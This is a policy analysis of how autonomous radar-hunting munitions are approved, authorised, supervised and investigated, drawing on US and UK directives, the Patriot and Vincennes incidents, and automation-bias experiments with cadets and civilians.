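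Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 the next year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so the cuts don't explain the whole decline. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track acquisition route. Staff told the GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception an enemy would use to fool the munition. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but identified no case of this happening.

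The directive still requires rigorous testing of a weapon outside the office's oversight, but the service that wants the munition may be the only one judging its tests. Outsiders also have less information because the office has removed its reports from public view. An official cited the danger that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

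Hegseth defended the trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a perfect weapon may die for lack of an adequate one, and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly drones change. But a flaw that testers miss becomes an operational risk once the weapon is in the field. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded systems into hitting American troops or local civilians.

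The Pentagon's newer plan for autonomous weapons relies more on experience with troops. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems it buys in quantity, according to a letter by two officials quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a realistic test, but it comes too late to provide evidence for the fielding review, because the directive counts a prototype in operational use as already fielded. The manager would therefore need the second approval before sending even a few munitions to war as a trial.

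### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. A waiver removes the scrutiny of several senior officials with different interests, but not the separate duties to conduct a legal review, test the weapon and design it for human judgment.

The directive does not define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a senior review once the emergency has passed. The munition could therefore enter service during a crisis and remain in use for years. A ministry copying the American system could easily improve on it by making each waiver expire after six months.

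The Senate committee's defence bill would put the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to Liang. The department could then no longer abolish the review simply by rewriting its directive.

### How Britain divides the decisions

Under Britain's JSP 936, projects with lower ethical risk stay with their organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, while those with higher risk go up to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which Britain is a party, also requires a legal review of any new weapon, whatever its risk level.

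A base-defence gun that used AI would not be automatically exempt because it was defensive. Officials would still have to assess its risk, though they would probably rate it lower than the munition's. The munition would probably need the second permanent secretary's approval, and perhaps a minister's if it was to hunt vehicles near towns.

The British system has a weakness similar to the American one. Too low a risk rating could keep the munition from being reviewed by top officials, as a favourable label could in the United States. JSP 936 would probably not apply at all to a munition that used no AI, whereas the American directive would still require senior review.

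The British approach works better for a weapon whose use changes gradually. If soldiers who had used the munition over open desert wanted to send it along a coastal road, British officials would have to re-examine both human control and the lines of responsibility. An American service would first have to decide whether the new surroundings differed "substantially" from the approved ones.

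## Authorising use: command levels, rules of engagement and mission limits

Even after senior officials approve a munition for service, launching it requires an order from a commander who has the authority to strike. The order must set limits that suit the weapon, the place and the time. It is the first point at which a government's promise about human responsibility applies to a named person.

### Who may order a strike

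Senior commanders usually approve only the riskiest strikes themselves and delegate the rest. What they delegate usually depends on the type of target, the civilian harm they expect, the area and the weapon. In an invented example, the commander of an artillery battery might be free to attack an enemy radar in open desert. She would need a brigade commander's approval if her staff expected any civilian casualties, and a general's if the radar stood in a town. The rank or office that must approve a given use of force is its authorisation level.

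Commanders record these arrangements in several kinds of order, which Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024). Rules of engagement permit or limit the use of force and of particular capabilities, and can specify which commanders may authorise an action. Targeting directives restrict which objects forces may attack and set out how to limit collateral damage, while tactical directives regulate a type of mission or restrict one weapon system. Military lawyers usually write the rules of engagement, and soldiers often carry only a simplified version on a card.

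This system depends on somebody knowing the target. Staff can estimate the civilian harm from striking a radar they have located, but not from striking one that a munition has not yet found. If the authorisation level were set by the most likely target, the battery commander could launch over the coastal district because most radars there are military. The munition might then hit a radar beside a school, a strike that would have needed a general's approval if a person had chosen the target.

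A safer rule would set the authorisation level by the worst strike that the mission's limits allow. More launches would then need approval from higher ranks, which would take longer. But a junior commander could keep the decision by narrowing the limits until the worst strike was one she was allowed to order, so the rule would usefully encourage tighter limits.

Vestner suggests that when AI is involved, the rules could also limit the system to a zone or a list of tasks, define the form of human control, and set time checks. They could specify which unexpected events an operator should report, when to refer a decision upwards and when to ask a lawyer. Rules of engagement usually come with a letter of authority that defines which level of command may change which parameter. This letter needs special care for an autonomous weapon, because adding twenty minutes to a search may look like a minor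 adjustment but makes more strikes possible. The officer who extends a mission should hold the authority that the longer mission would have needed from the start.

Vestner thinks rules of engagement suit AI because they are concrete but easy to change. That flexibility is also a risk, since a commander under pressure can loosen the rules during an operation. Armed forces usually keep the rules secret, so outsiders may not learn of the change for years.

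### Six limits and what they cost

The UN expert group's December 2025 draft lists several of the limits below but gives no figures. The commander has to supply them.

| Limit | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | The munition attacks only objects that match one profile, such as one model of radar | It passes over other threats, including a radar the enemy has modified |
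| Area | Staff can check what else inside the boundary might match the profile | A radar that the enemy drives across the boundary is safe |
| Time window | The latest reconnaissance is still roughly accurate | A radar whose crew keeps it switched off until the window closes survives |
| Number of engagements | A mistake can repeat only so many times | Targets may remain, and attacking them takes another mission and another approval |
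| Live link | An operator can watch and cancel | An enemy can defeat the munition by jamming, and radio signals may reveal the operator's position |
| Conditions for abort | The mission ends if a stated assumption fails | False alarms waste munitions, and an enemy who learns the conditions can trigger them |

A narrow target class helps most when nothing civilian resembles the target. If a civil airfield's radar gives off the same signal as a military one, the commander has to draw the mission area to exclude the airfield. Limits on area and time also depend on each other, so a long mission may be acceptable over a small patch of desert but not over a large one.

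It is easy to write abort conditions that don't work. "Abort if civilians appear" will not work for a munition that detects only radar signals, unless an operator is watching by some other means and can still send it commands. Without a communications link, the munition's own sensors must be able to measure every abort condition.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions already uses a numerical limit to regulate weapons that find their own targets. It exempts certain munitions from its ban if they contain fewer than ten submunitions and meet other conditions. According to the ICRC, each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself. The limit applies to a munition's design rather than a commander's mission, but it weakens the claim that numbers have no place in rules of this kind.

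A commander must first decide whether to use an autonomous weapon at all, and the six limits do not cover that decision. In the ICRC's view, she does not meet the duty to take feasible precautions just because the weapon can deactivate itself, and she cannot skip a precaution because the weapon does not allow it. If a missile aimed by a person would achieve the same result and let that person hold fire when a bus passes, the law may require her to use the missile. If she chooses the autonomous weapon, a good mission order would record why.

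### A worked mission with invented figures

Suppose the commander wants to destroy the air-defence radars in an area of 4 km by 3 km. She plans to release six radar-hunting munitions, which will operate for 40 minutes and can each strike once. Testers have told her that each engagement has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a wrong object. These figures are invented.

Each engagement has a 0.98 chance of hitting a right object. If the errors are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all six go right is 0.98 multiplied by itself six times:

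1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114

If each munition has an independent 2 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 11 per cent when all six strike (1 − 0.98⁶) and about 4 per cent when two strike (1 − 0.98²).

If two per cent of engagements go wrong, a mission with six engagements has about a one in nine chance of a wrong strike, which most commanders would want to discuss with a superior. If the superior permits ten such missions, with up to 60 engagements in total, the chance of at least one wrong strike rises to about 70 per cent. The superior should therefore expect a wrong strike somewhere in the series, even though each mission commander can reasonably expect her own mission to go well. This is a reason to make somebody senior sign for the series as well as for the weapon.

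Limiting the number of engagements per mission means the commander can check the first results before she releases more munitions. It does not make any single strike safer. Three missions with two munitions each have the same combined risk, 11 per cent, as one mission with six.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the six munitions have the same sensor, software and target profile and search the same ground in the same conditions. The ICRC lists the time of day, the weather and enemy deception among the factors that can affect a weapon's sensors. Any of these could cause errors in all six at once, as could a civil radar just inside the boundary if it matched the target profile.

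Suppose, as an extreme case, that every error has the same cause, which is present in one mission out of fifty and makes all six munitions hit wrong objects. Each engagement still has a 2 per cent chance of error, and a hundred missions still produce about twelve wrong strikes on average. But the chance of any error in a given mission falls from 11 per cent to 2, and a mission that goes wrong produces six wrong strikes. Releasing only two munitions would leave the chance of a bad mission at 2 per cent but limit the damage to two wrong strikes. Whether or not the errors are independent, the commander does better to release two, check what they hit, and then decide about the other four.

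The 2 per cent error rate may also be wrong for this place. If the testers measured it in a desert and the true rate near the coast is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one error in six is about 47 per cent. She cannot discover by calculation whether the rate applies here, so someone has to tell her where the tests took place. She also needs to be told what the munitions hit when they missed, because a wrecked lorry and an occupied house both count as wrong objects.

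IHL does not set a chance of error above which a launch becomes unlawful. The ICRC would consider it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. An 11 per cent chance of some error is not enough to determine whether an attack is indiscriminate by that test. A known civil radar inside the boundary with a signal matching the target's would probably make it so, even if the weapon performed very well on average in testing.

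### Who signs, and what happens if the link drops

Armed forces divide the paperwork differently, but the worked mission would need something like the following signatures.

| Person | What he or she signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Force commander | Rules of engagement that allow this weapon, with a maximum area, duration and number of engagements | Permitting missions of this kind, and their combined risk |
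| Intelligence officer | A statement of what is in the 12 square kilometres and when someone last looked | The statement's accuracy and age |
| Legal adviser | Written advice on the proposed limits | The advice, but not the decision to launch |
| Mission commander | The mission order, with all six limits and an instruction for a lost link | The launch, and every strike she could have foreseen within the limits |
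| Operator | A record that the settings in the munitions match the order | The settings, and acting on the conditions for abort |

When five people sign, each may rely on the other four. The mission commander's signature has to cover the whole mission, including her decision to trust the intelligence and the legal advice. She should not sign if she cannot explain what the operator loaded into the munitions.

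Suppose jamming cuts the link after fifteen minutes, when one munition has struck and five are still searching. Her order might require any munition out of contact for two minutes to stop searching, fly to a marked stretch of empty ground and destroy itself. She could then lose all five munitions with several radars still working. She could instead let them search for another ten minutes in the half of the area where scouts have found no civilians.

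The second instruction is riskier than it looks because jamming suggests that the enemy knows about the attack, and that enemy may also be transmitting false radar signals. The testers' 2 per cent figure is therefore less reliable when nobody can watch the weapon. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must break off or ask its operator for input, and without a link it can only break off.

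Losing the link can also make a limit on engagements fail. If the commander releases six munitions but allows only two strikes among them, the munitions must exchange signals to count the strikes. If jamming stops those signals, each munition may behave as if no other has struck, and the only limit that jamming cannot remove is the number of munitions released.

### Draft procedures from the Australian Army

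The officer who wrote in The Cove about a commander with ninety seconds to approve a strike also drafted five procedures that a unit could try before official doctrine arrives. These procedures are among the few public attempts to write such an order for AI.

Under the drafts, the operator reads out the recommended target, the software's confidence score, the identity of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. The unit flags a recommendation if its data are of unknown origin, if a partner country supplied it or if the model was recently updated. A flag changes what the unit must document and when it must hold a review, but does not stop the strike. A second officer must approve any strike above a set threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm. A legal officer asks five scripted questions before the strike, and afterwards the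 unit files a record that feeds into a wider review.

The best of the legal officer's questions is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". That question stops the commander from treating a confidence score as proof. Another is whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner built into the tool. The last is what the commander would want to know if she had ten more seconds, which might bring out a doubt nobody had found time to mention.

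But in the article's scenario the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice, or six seconds per question. A conscientious officer could hardly check the origin of the data in that time, so most of the answers would have to be prepared before the recommendation arrived. The drafts also leave each unit to fill in the threshold, the rank of the second officer and the longest acceptable delay, which determine who may authorise what. The author presents the procedures only as examples to prompt such work, so the omission is a gap more than a mistake.

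The procedures assume that a person will approve one identified target. When a munition picks the target, any confidence score comes after launch, and there may be nobody to hear it. Most of the drafts could still be adapted for use before launch. The operator would read out the target profile, the limits, the error rate in similar surroundings and the age of the intelligence. The legal officer's first question would become whether everything in the area that matches the profile is a lawful target on the evidence the unit holds. It would be much harder to answer yes to that question, and in the coastal district the answer would be no.

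Requiring a second officer is the easiest measure to transfer to autonomous weapons, because there is more time before a planned launch than in a ninety-second decision. The requirement could apply above a set number of engagements, or whenever there is a civilian object inside the boundary. The author also wants Australia's defence department to publish a framework that sorts procedures by the phase of targeting, the pace of operations and the role of AI. One of those roles is "recommendation with execution", which would probably cover a weapon that chooses and strikes its own targets.

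### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

American commanders use joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, and Bloomberg News reported on the new text in June. The document is unclassified, but the latest publicly available edition is from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

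A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had similarly told a Senate committee, at about the time the doctrine was approved, that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

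The reply is consistent with the doctrine because the official described the present and the chapter is about the future. The doctrine partly supports the claim that American forces keep a human in the loop in practice, but it also shows that planners are preparing to change that practice. The reply is harder to reconcile with some existing weapons. The Lieber Institute says that the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, can reportedly select and engage targets autonomously, although that does not show how crews use it.

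If software initiated strikes and a person only monitored them, each strike would go ahead unless she objected, instead of waiting for her to act. Her silence would then count as approval, and an investigator might be unable to tell whether it meant consent or distraction. Rules of engagement for such a system would need to specify who may switch it on, how many actions one person may monitor, and which actions still require explicit approval. Whether people can monitor well depends on their training and what their screens show them.

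The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. Responsibility for timing is awkward when software initiates the strike, because the commander did not choose the moment. She can really be responsible only for the time window she set beforehand.

The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for its drones and robots, and wants it to begin work by October 2027. The command's mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces in large numbers, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command succeeds, ordinary field commanders will have far more autonomous weapons to launch, and the question of which rank may launch them will come up far more often.

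### One approval for many strikes

The commander in the worked mission signs once, and up to six strikes follow. The ICRC acknowledges that experts disagree about whether these are six attacks or one, and about whether an attack begins at launch or when the weapon finds a target. It proposes treating each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human is certain to be able to judge it. It cites as a precedent the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several rules for attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

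On this view, the commander launches six attacks with one signature and must be able to justify each of them. If the mission were a single attack, she could weigh the value of destroying five radars against the harm done by the sixth strike. The ICRC would let her consider the strikes' combined military advantage only if they belong to one finite operation, such as an attack on an air-defence system. That condition would exclude six unrelated lorries, but her six radars probably meet it.

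A mission order for an autonomous munition needs narrower limits than rules of engagement written for people. Commanders have always approved many strikes at once, and a general who issues rules of engagement to a thousand soldiers does not see most of the shots they fire. But each soldier applies the rules to what is in front of him and can hold his fire if the order does not fit the facts. Nobody does this for a munition after launch unless an operator is watching through a working link, so the limits in the mission order have to replace part of the soldier's judgment.

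Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit. He added that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Better testing can provide some of that confidence, but the commander also has to intend something definite. If she orders the destruction of radars across a coastal district for six hours, it is unclear whether she intends to include a radar at a civil airfield. One way to test an order is to ask her whether she would approve a strike on each kind of object the munition could hit within the order's limits, and to treat the order as too wide if she would refuse any of them.

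The lawyers whom Lyngaas interviewed asked when, and how often, a human needs to take part. The law does not specify how often. A practical answer is to let an approval expire when the facts behind it may have changed. In the worked mission, the commander's first signature could cover two munitions and twenty minutes. She would have to look at the results before signing for the other four, so if one of the first two had hit the airfield, she would find out while the rest were still on the ground.

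## Training operators and designing what they see

A commander who must check two strikes before releasing four more munitions has to understand what she is looking at. Her operator needs the same understanding, enough time to judge what his screen shows, and a working way to stop an attack. If any of these is missing, the mission order still names a responsible person, but that person has little control over the attack.

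An operator who has a minute to decide but no way to cancel the attack can only watch. If he has the time and the means but wrongly believes the munition can distinguish a civil radar from a military one, he will see no reason to intervene.

### What the policies require

The US Department of Defense's directive requires readily understandable screens, and the department gives the example of a screen that clearly indicates which actions operators have to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. This matters when a munition can strike with or without approval, because an operator who thinks he has to approve each strike may wait for a request that never comes.

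The department also counts "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of weapon failure, alongside jamming, decoys and coding errors. A service required to minimise failures must therefore treat a confusing screen as a defect in the weapon, even if a better operator might have coped with it.

The services must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. But they have to certify only the operators, even though the commander chooses the area, duration and target profile, and the commander's mistakes can affect every strike in the mission.

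Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Political Declaration of 2023 calls on states to train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI, partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The UN expert group's May 2025 draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the same bias. Neither text recommends a technique for doing so, and the American directive does not mention automation bias. None of the three documents limits how many weapons one person may supervise or sets a minimum time for a decision.

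### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot system also wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the Patriots apparently also intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and official investigators called the system a "substantial success". Still, two of the eleven objects the batteries apparently destroyed were friendly aircraft.

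The investigators, a task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005), found that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned "to trust the system's software", in passages quoted by MIT Technology Review. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to approve each shot, but is much less suitable when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. The task force concluded that the operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported.

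An officer who doubted the software had little other information to rely on. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking those aircraft.

The Army had also trained Patriot crews mostly for the situation in which trusting the software made most sense. For twelve years it had taught control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

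The screen may have made this worse. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) criticise an older Patriot display for clutter and a lack of immediate feedback, and note that the simulators did not prepare crews for false targets. The slides are consistent with the Army's account of its training, but they are not an official finding.

*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army Research Laboratory team recommended giving operators more effective control and re-examining how much expertise a crew needs. The second recommendation is easy to overlook because automation can make a weapon seem simple enough for less experienced crews, but the decisions left to them are the ones the software handles worst. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led the later work on keeping Patriot crews vigilant, wrote a report on automation in weapons that drew on the incidents.

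A supervised weapon of this kind would probably be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review, so the service's own training and certification would be among the main protections against a repeat.

### What a course would have to teach

The operator of the radar-hunting munition needs the same facts about its error rate as his commander does, and must also recognise the conditions in which it fails. A good course would show him recordings of past failures and ask him to spot each failure before the munition strikes.

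An operator also needs to know how a confidence display can mislead him. Suppose, in an invented example, that the software flags 90 of every 100 military radars and 5 of every 100 civil ones. On a test range with equal numbers of each, about 95 per cent of the flagged radars are military (90 out of 95), and the designers might put that figure on the screen. Along a coast with twenty civil radars for every military one, the same software flags 100 civil radars for every 90 military ones, so only about 47 per cent of its flags are correct, but the screen still shows 95. A course can teach an operator to ask how common the target is in his area, although it would be better to change the display.

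The hardest thing to teach an operator is when to refuse. He could learn a short list of grounds, such as surroundings in which nobody has tested the weapon, outdated intelligence, or a second source that contradicts what is on the screen. His superiors would also have to practise accepting refusals. If every exercise rewards the fastest crew, he will learn that hesitation is a fault, regardless of what is in the manual.

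Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Training that taught only distrust of the system would not have helped them.

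### Experiments on trusting the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people weigh such advice. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden.

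In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

People with a little background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated probability of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects this. If so, a one-day introduction to AI could make operators more credulous than they would be with no training.

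The result has limits. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the top of the curve is probably based on few people. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake, and in untimed practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

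In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

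The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is roughly what a commander would want, provided the description of the testing is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier studies, including a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military, had mostly examined attitudes to AI.

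The experiment cannot establish that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets volunteered, were better at the task from the start, and took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time AI was more familiar. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, which makes general AI education a less convincing explanation.

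The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted a rejection whenever somebody kept their answer after receiving correct advice. The number of rounds in their table suggests that they included people who had already answered correctly.

A more important limit for autonomous weapons is that neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gives no warning. This error is the main risk for an operator supervising a munition that strikes by itself. Nobody asks him to approve the strike on the airfield's radar, so he has to notice the problem and intervene unprompted.

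### Ten seconds per decision

Suppose one operator supervises twelve munitions, and each needs a decision from him every two minutes. He then has to make 360 decisions an hour, which gives him 10 seconds for each if he never looks away.

Even this assumes the requests arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, at the same average rate, and each takes him exactly 8 seconds, he is busy 80 per cent of the time. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 16 seconds before he starts on a request (0.8 × 8 ÷ (2 × 0.2)). If a munition strikes unless he objects within 15 seconds, it would often strike before he had looked at the request.

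The aircraft experiments give some idea of what a person can judge in 10 seconds. Participants had to compare the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail with a guide. With no time limit, the cadets correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft. Participants had 10 seconds for the first identification alone, before any advice arrived, while the operator has to do everything in 10 seconds.

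The operator could perhaps check whether a radar lies inside the mission boundary or whether its signal resembles the approved type, but he could hardly also find out who lives nearby and weigh their lives against the radar's military value. If the commander has not settled those questions before launch, nobody will settle them during the mission.

The volume of decisions also makes small error rates matter. If 5 per cent of the software's recommendations were wrong, the operator would see 18 wrong ones an hour. At the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, he would accept about three of them every two hours. The real number could be higher, because the cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator in a hurry may look at the recommendation first.

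### Four remedies

To reduce automation bias, a ministry could give each operator fewer weapons to supervise, make operators wait before approving a strike, add a second reviewer, or run drills in which instructors plant errors. The evidence for these methods is mostly indirect, and Kahn and colleagues write that states are still working out which ones work best.

| Remedy | What supports it | What it costs |
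|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems per operator | Simple arithmetic: four systems instead of twelve leave 30 seconds per decision | Three operators instead of one |
| Forced delay | It guarantees time to check, but not that anyone uses it | Missed targets, and danger to anyone under attack |
| Second reviewer | Two independent checks catch more errors than one | Twice the staff, and more time if they work in turn |
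| Drills with seeded errors | Studies linking steady accuracy to more automation bias | Simulator time, and a risk of teaching too much suspicion |

Reducing the number of systems per operator is the most dependable remedy, because the other three also take up the operator's time. Armed forces will like it least, since a main attraction of autonomy is that one person can run many weapons.

Forcing a delay without giving each operator fewer systems to supervise could do harm. If the software made the operator look at each request for at least 20 seconds, he could handle only six of the twelve that arrive every two minutes. That is acceptable for a munition if an unanswered request means no strike, but a warship under missile attack could be lost.

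A second reviewer is more useful if they use a different source from the first, such as the radar planes that the Patriot batteries could not consult. If each of two reviewers accepted 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations and their errors were independent, both would accept the same one only 0.7 per cent of the time. But two people who look at the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake, and the second may simply trust the first.

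The case for seeding errors in training comes from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote. People assisted by constantly accurate automation made significantly more automation-bias errors than people whose automation varied in accuracy. A munition that is right 98 per cent of the time may therefore be harder to supervise than one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because its operator gets less practice at catching mistakes. Seeded errors would provide some of that practice. Instructors should keep them out of live missions, where a missed error could kill somebody.

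Interface design can also help. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Designers could apply this by hiding the software's recommendation until the operator has entered his own judgment, as the aircraft experiments did. Entering a judgment first takes several seconds, so this would work for an operator supervising four systems but would probably fail for one supervising twelve.

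### The Senate's proposed skills assessment

The Army identified the loss of skill among its Patriot officers only after the shootdowns. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to look for such losses in advance. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), which they introduced on 4 June, would require an assessment of how AI affects the skills of military personnel, to start by August 2027. Liang reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the proposal into its annual defence bill, which is still unfinished.

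Researchers would measure how well people perform a task before they use AI, while they use it routinely, and after they lose access to it. They would also measure how long people take to regain their earlier level, and identify the jobs in which lost skills are hardest to recover. The assessment would cover overreliance on AI, "miscalibrated confidence in system outputs", and whether current training prepares people to work when an enemy has disabled their systems.

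This would produce better evidence than a single survey of cadets, especially if the researchers tested experienced operators on the weapons they use. For the munition's operator, the most useful test would compare how well he recognises a civil radar without the software before and after a year of relying on it.

The timetable is awkward, though. The first report would be due one year after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the Pentagon could start the assessment in August 2027 and have to report four months later. The long-term findings would follow after three years, when the services may already have bought large numbers of autonomous weapons. Both reports would go to the congressional defence committees, and the Pentagon would not have to publish them.

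## Recording and investigating incidents

When a strike goes wrong, keeping the promise that humans stay responsible means that someone has to answer for it. Suppose the radar-hunting munition has destroyed a civil airfield's radar and killed two technicians. A commander signed the mission order, an operator loaded the settings, and other people had tested and approved the weapon long before. To judge what each of them did, investigators have to know what happened during the flight, but the sensor that detected the radar blew up with the munition.

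### The records an inquiry needs

| Record | What investigators learn from it | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Mission order and limits | What the commander authorised, and on what information | The unit's files |
| Loaded settings and software version | Whether the munition flew with the limits she ordered and the software that testers had approved | The control station and the manufacturer |
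| Sensor data | What the munition detected | On board, unless it transmitted them |
| Target selection record | Which profile the signal matched, how closely, and what else the munition passed over | On board, unless it transmitted it |
| Operator's display | What he could have known, and when | The control station |
| Operator's actions | What he did or failed to do | The control station |

The records are most useful together. If the order allowed twenty minutes and the loaded settings allowed two hundred, investigators would start with the operator. If the order and the settings matched, they would ask why the order let the munition search near an airfield.

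Ministries are probably most likely to forget to record what the operator's display showed. An operator who let a strike go ahead may have acted sensibly on a screen that showed a military radar with 95 per cent confidence, but he can't prove it without a recording.

Published policies require only some of this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that personnel can audit, but engineers may be able to audit a system that kept no data from a particular flight. The Senate's unfinished defence bill would also require records of target selection. Britain's written statement of control describes only the planned arrangement for control. The 2026 summit text recommends audit trails, and the UN expert group called for investigations after dropping the word "traceability". None of these texts clearly requires a recording of what the operator saw.

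Someone also has to decide that an inquiry is necessary. The Pentagon's separate directive on the law of war, 2311.01, requires units to report incidents when credible information points to a possible violation. A commander who thinks her munition malfunctioned may see no possible violation and report nothing. The Senate's bill would help because, according to NOTUS, it would require the Pentagon to report incidents related to autonomous weapons.

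### The steps of an inquiry

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence. The unit should copy the control station's recordings before the system overwrites them, set aside unused munitions from the same batch, and stop engineers from updating the software, which might fix the fault and erase the version that caused it. The manufacturer may hold data that the armed force doesn't, so the purchase contract has to give investigators access to it.

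If the munition sent back the radar signal it detected, engineers can then look for the failure by playing the signal through the same version of the software. A second match would point to the target profile or the recognition software, and engineers could vary the signal to find out which feature caused the match. If the signal does not match again, they would examine the settings, the sensor and possible enemy deception. Investigators may also find that nothing failed because the civil radar fitted the profile the commander chose. A finding of "technical malfunction" would then be false.

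Investigators next need to trace the human decisions back from the operator to the commander, the officials who approved the weapon for coastal areas, and the testers. For each person, they need to establish what he or she decided and when, what information was available at the time, and what the job required. If the testers had warned about airfield radars but the warning never reached the commander, they should turn to whoever was supposed to pass it on.

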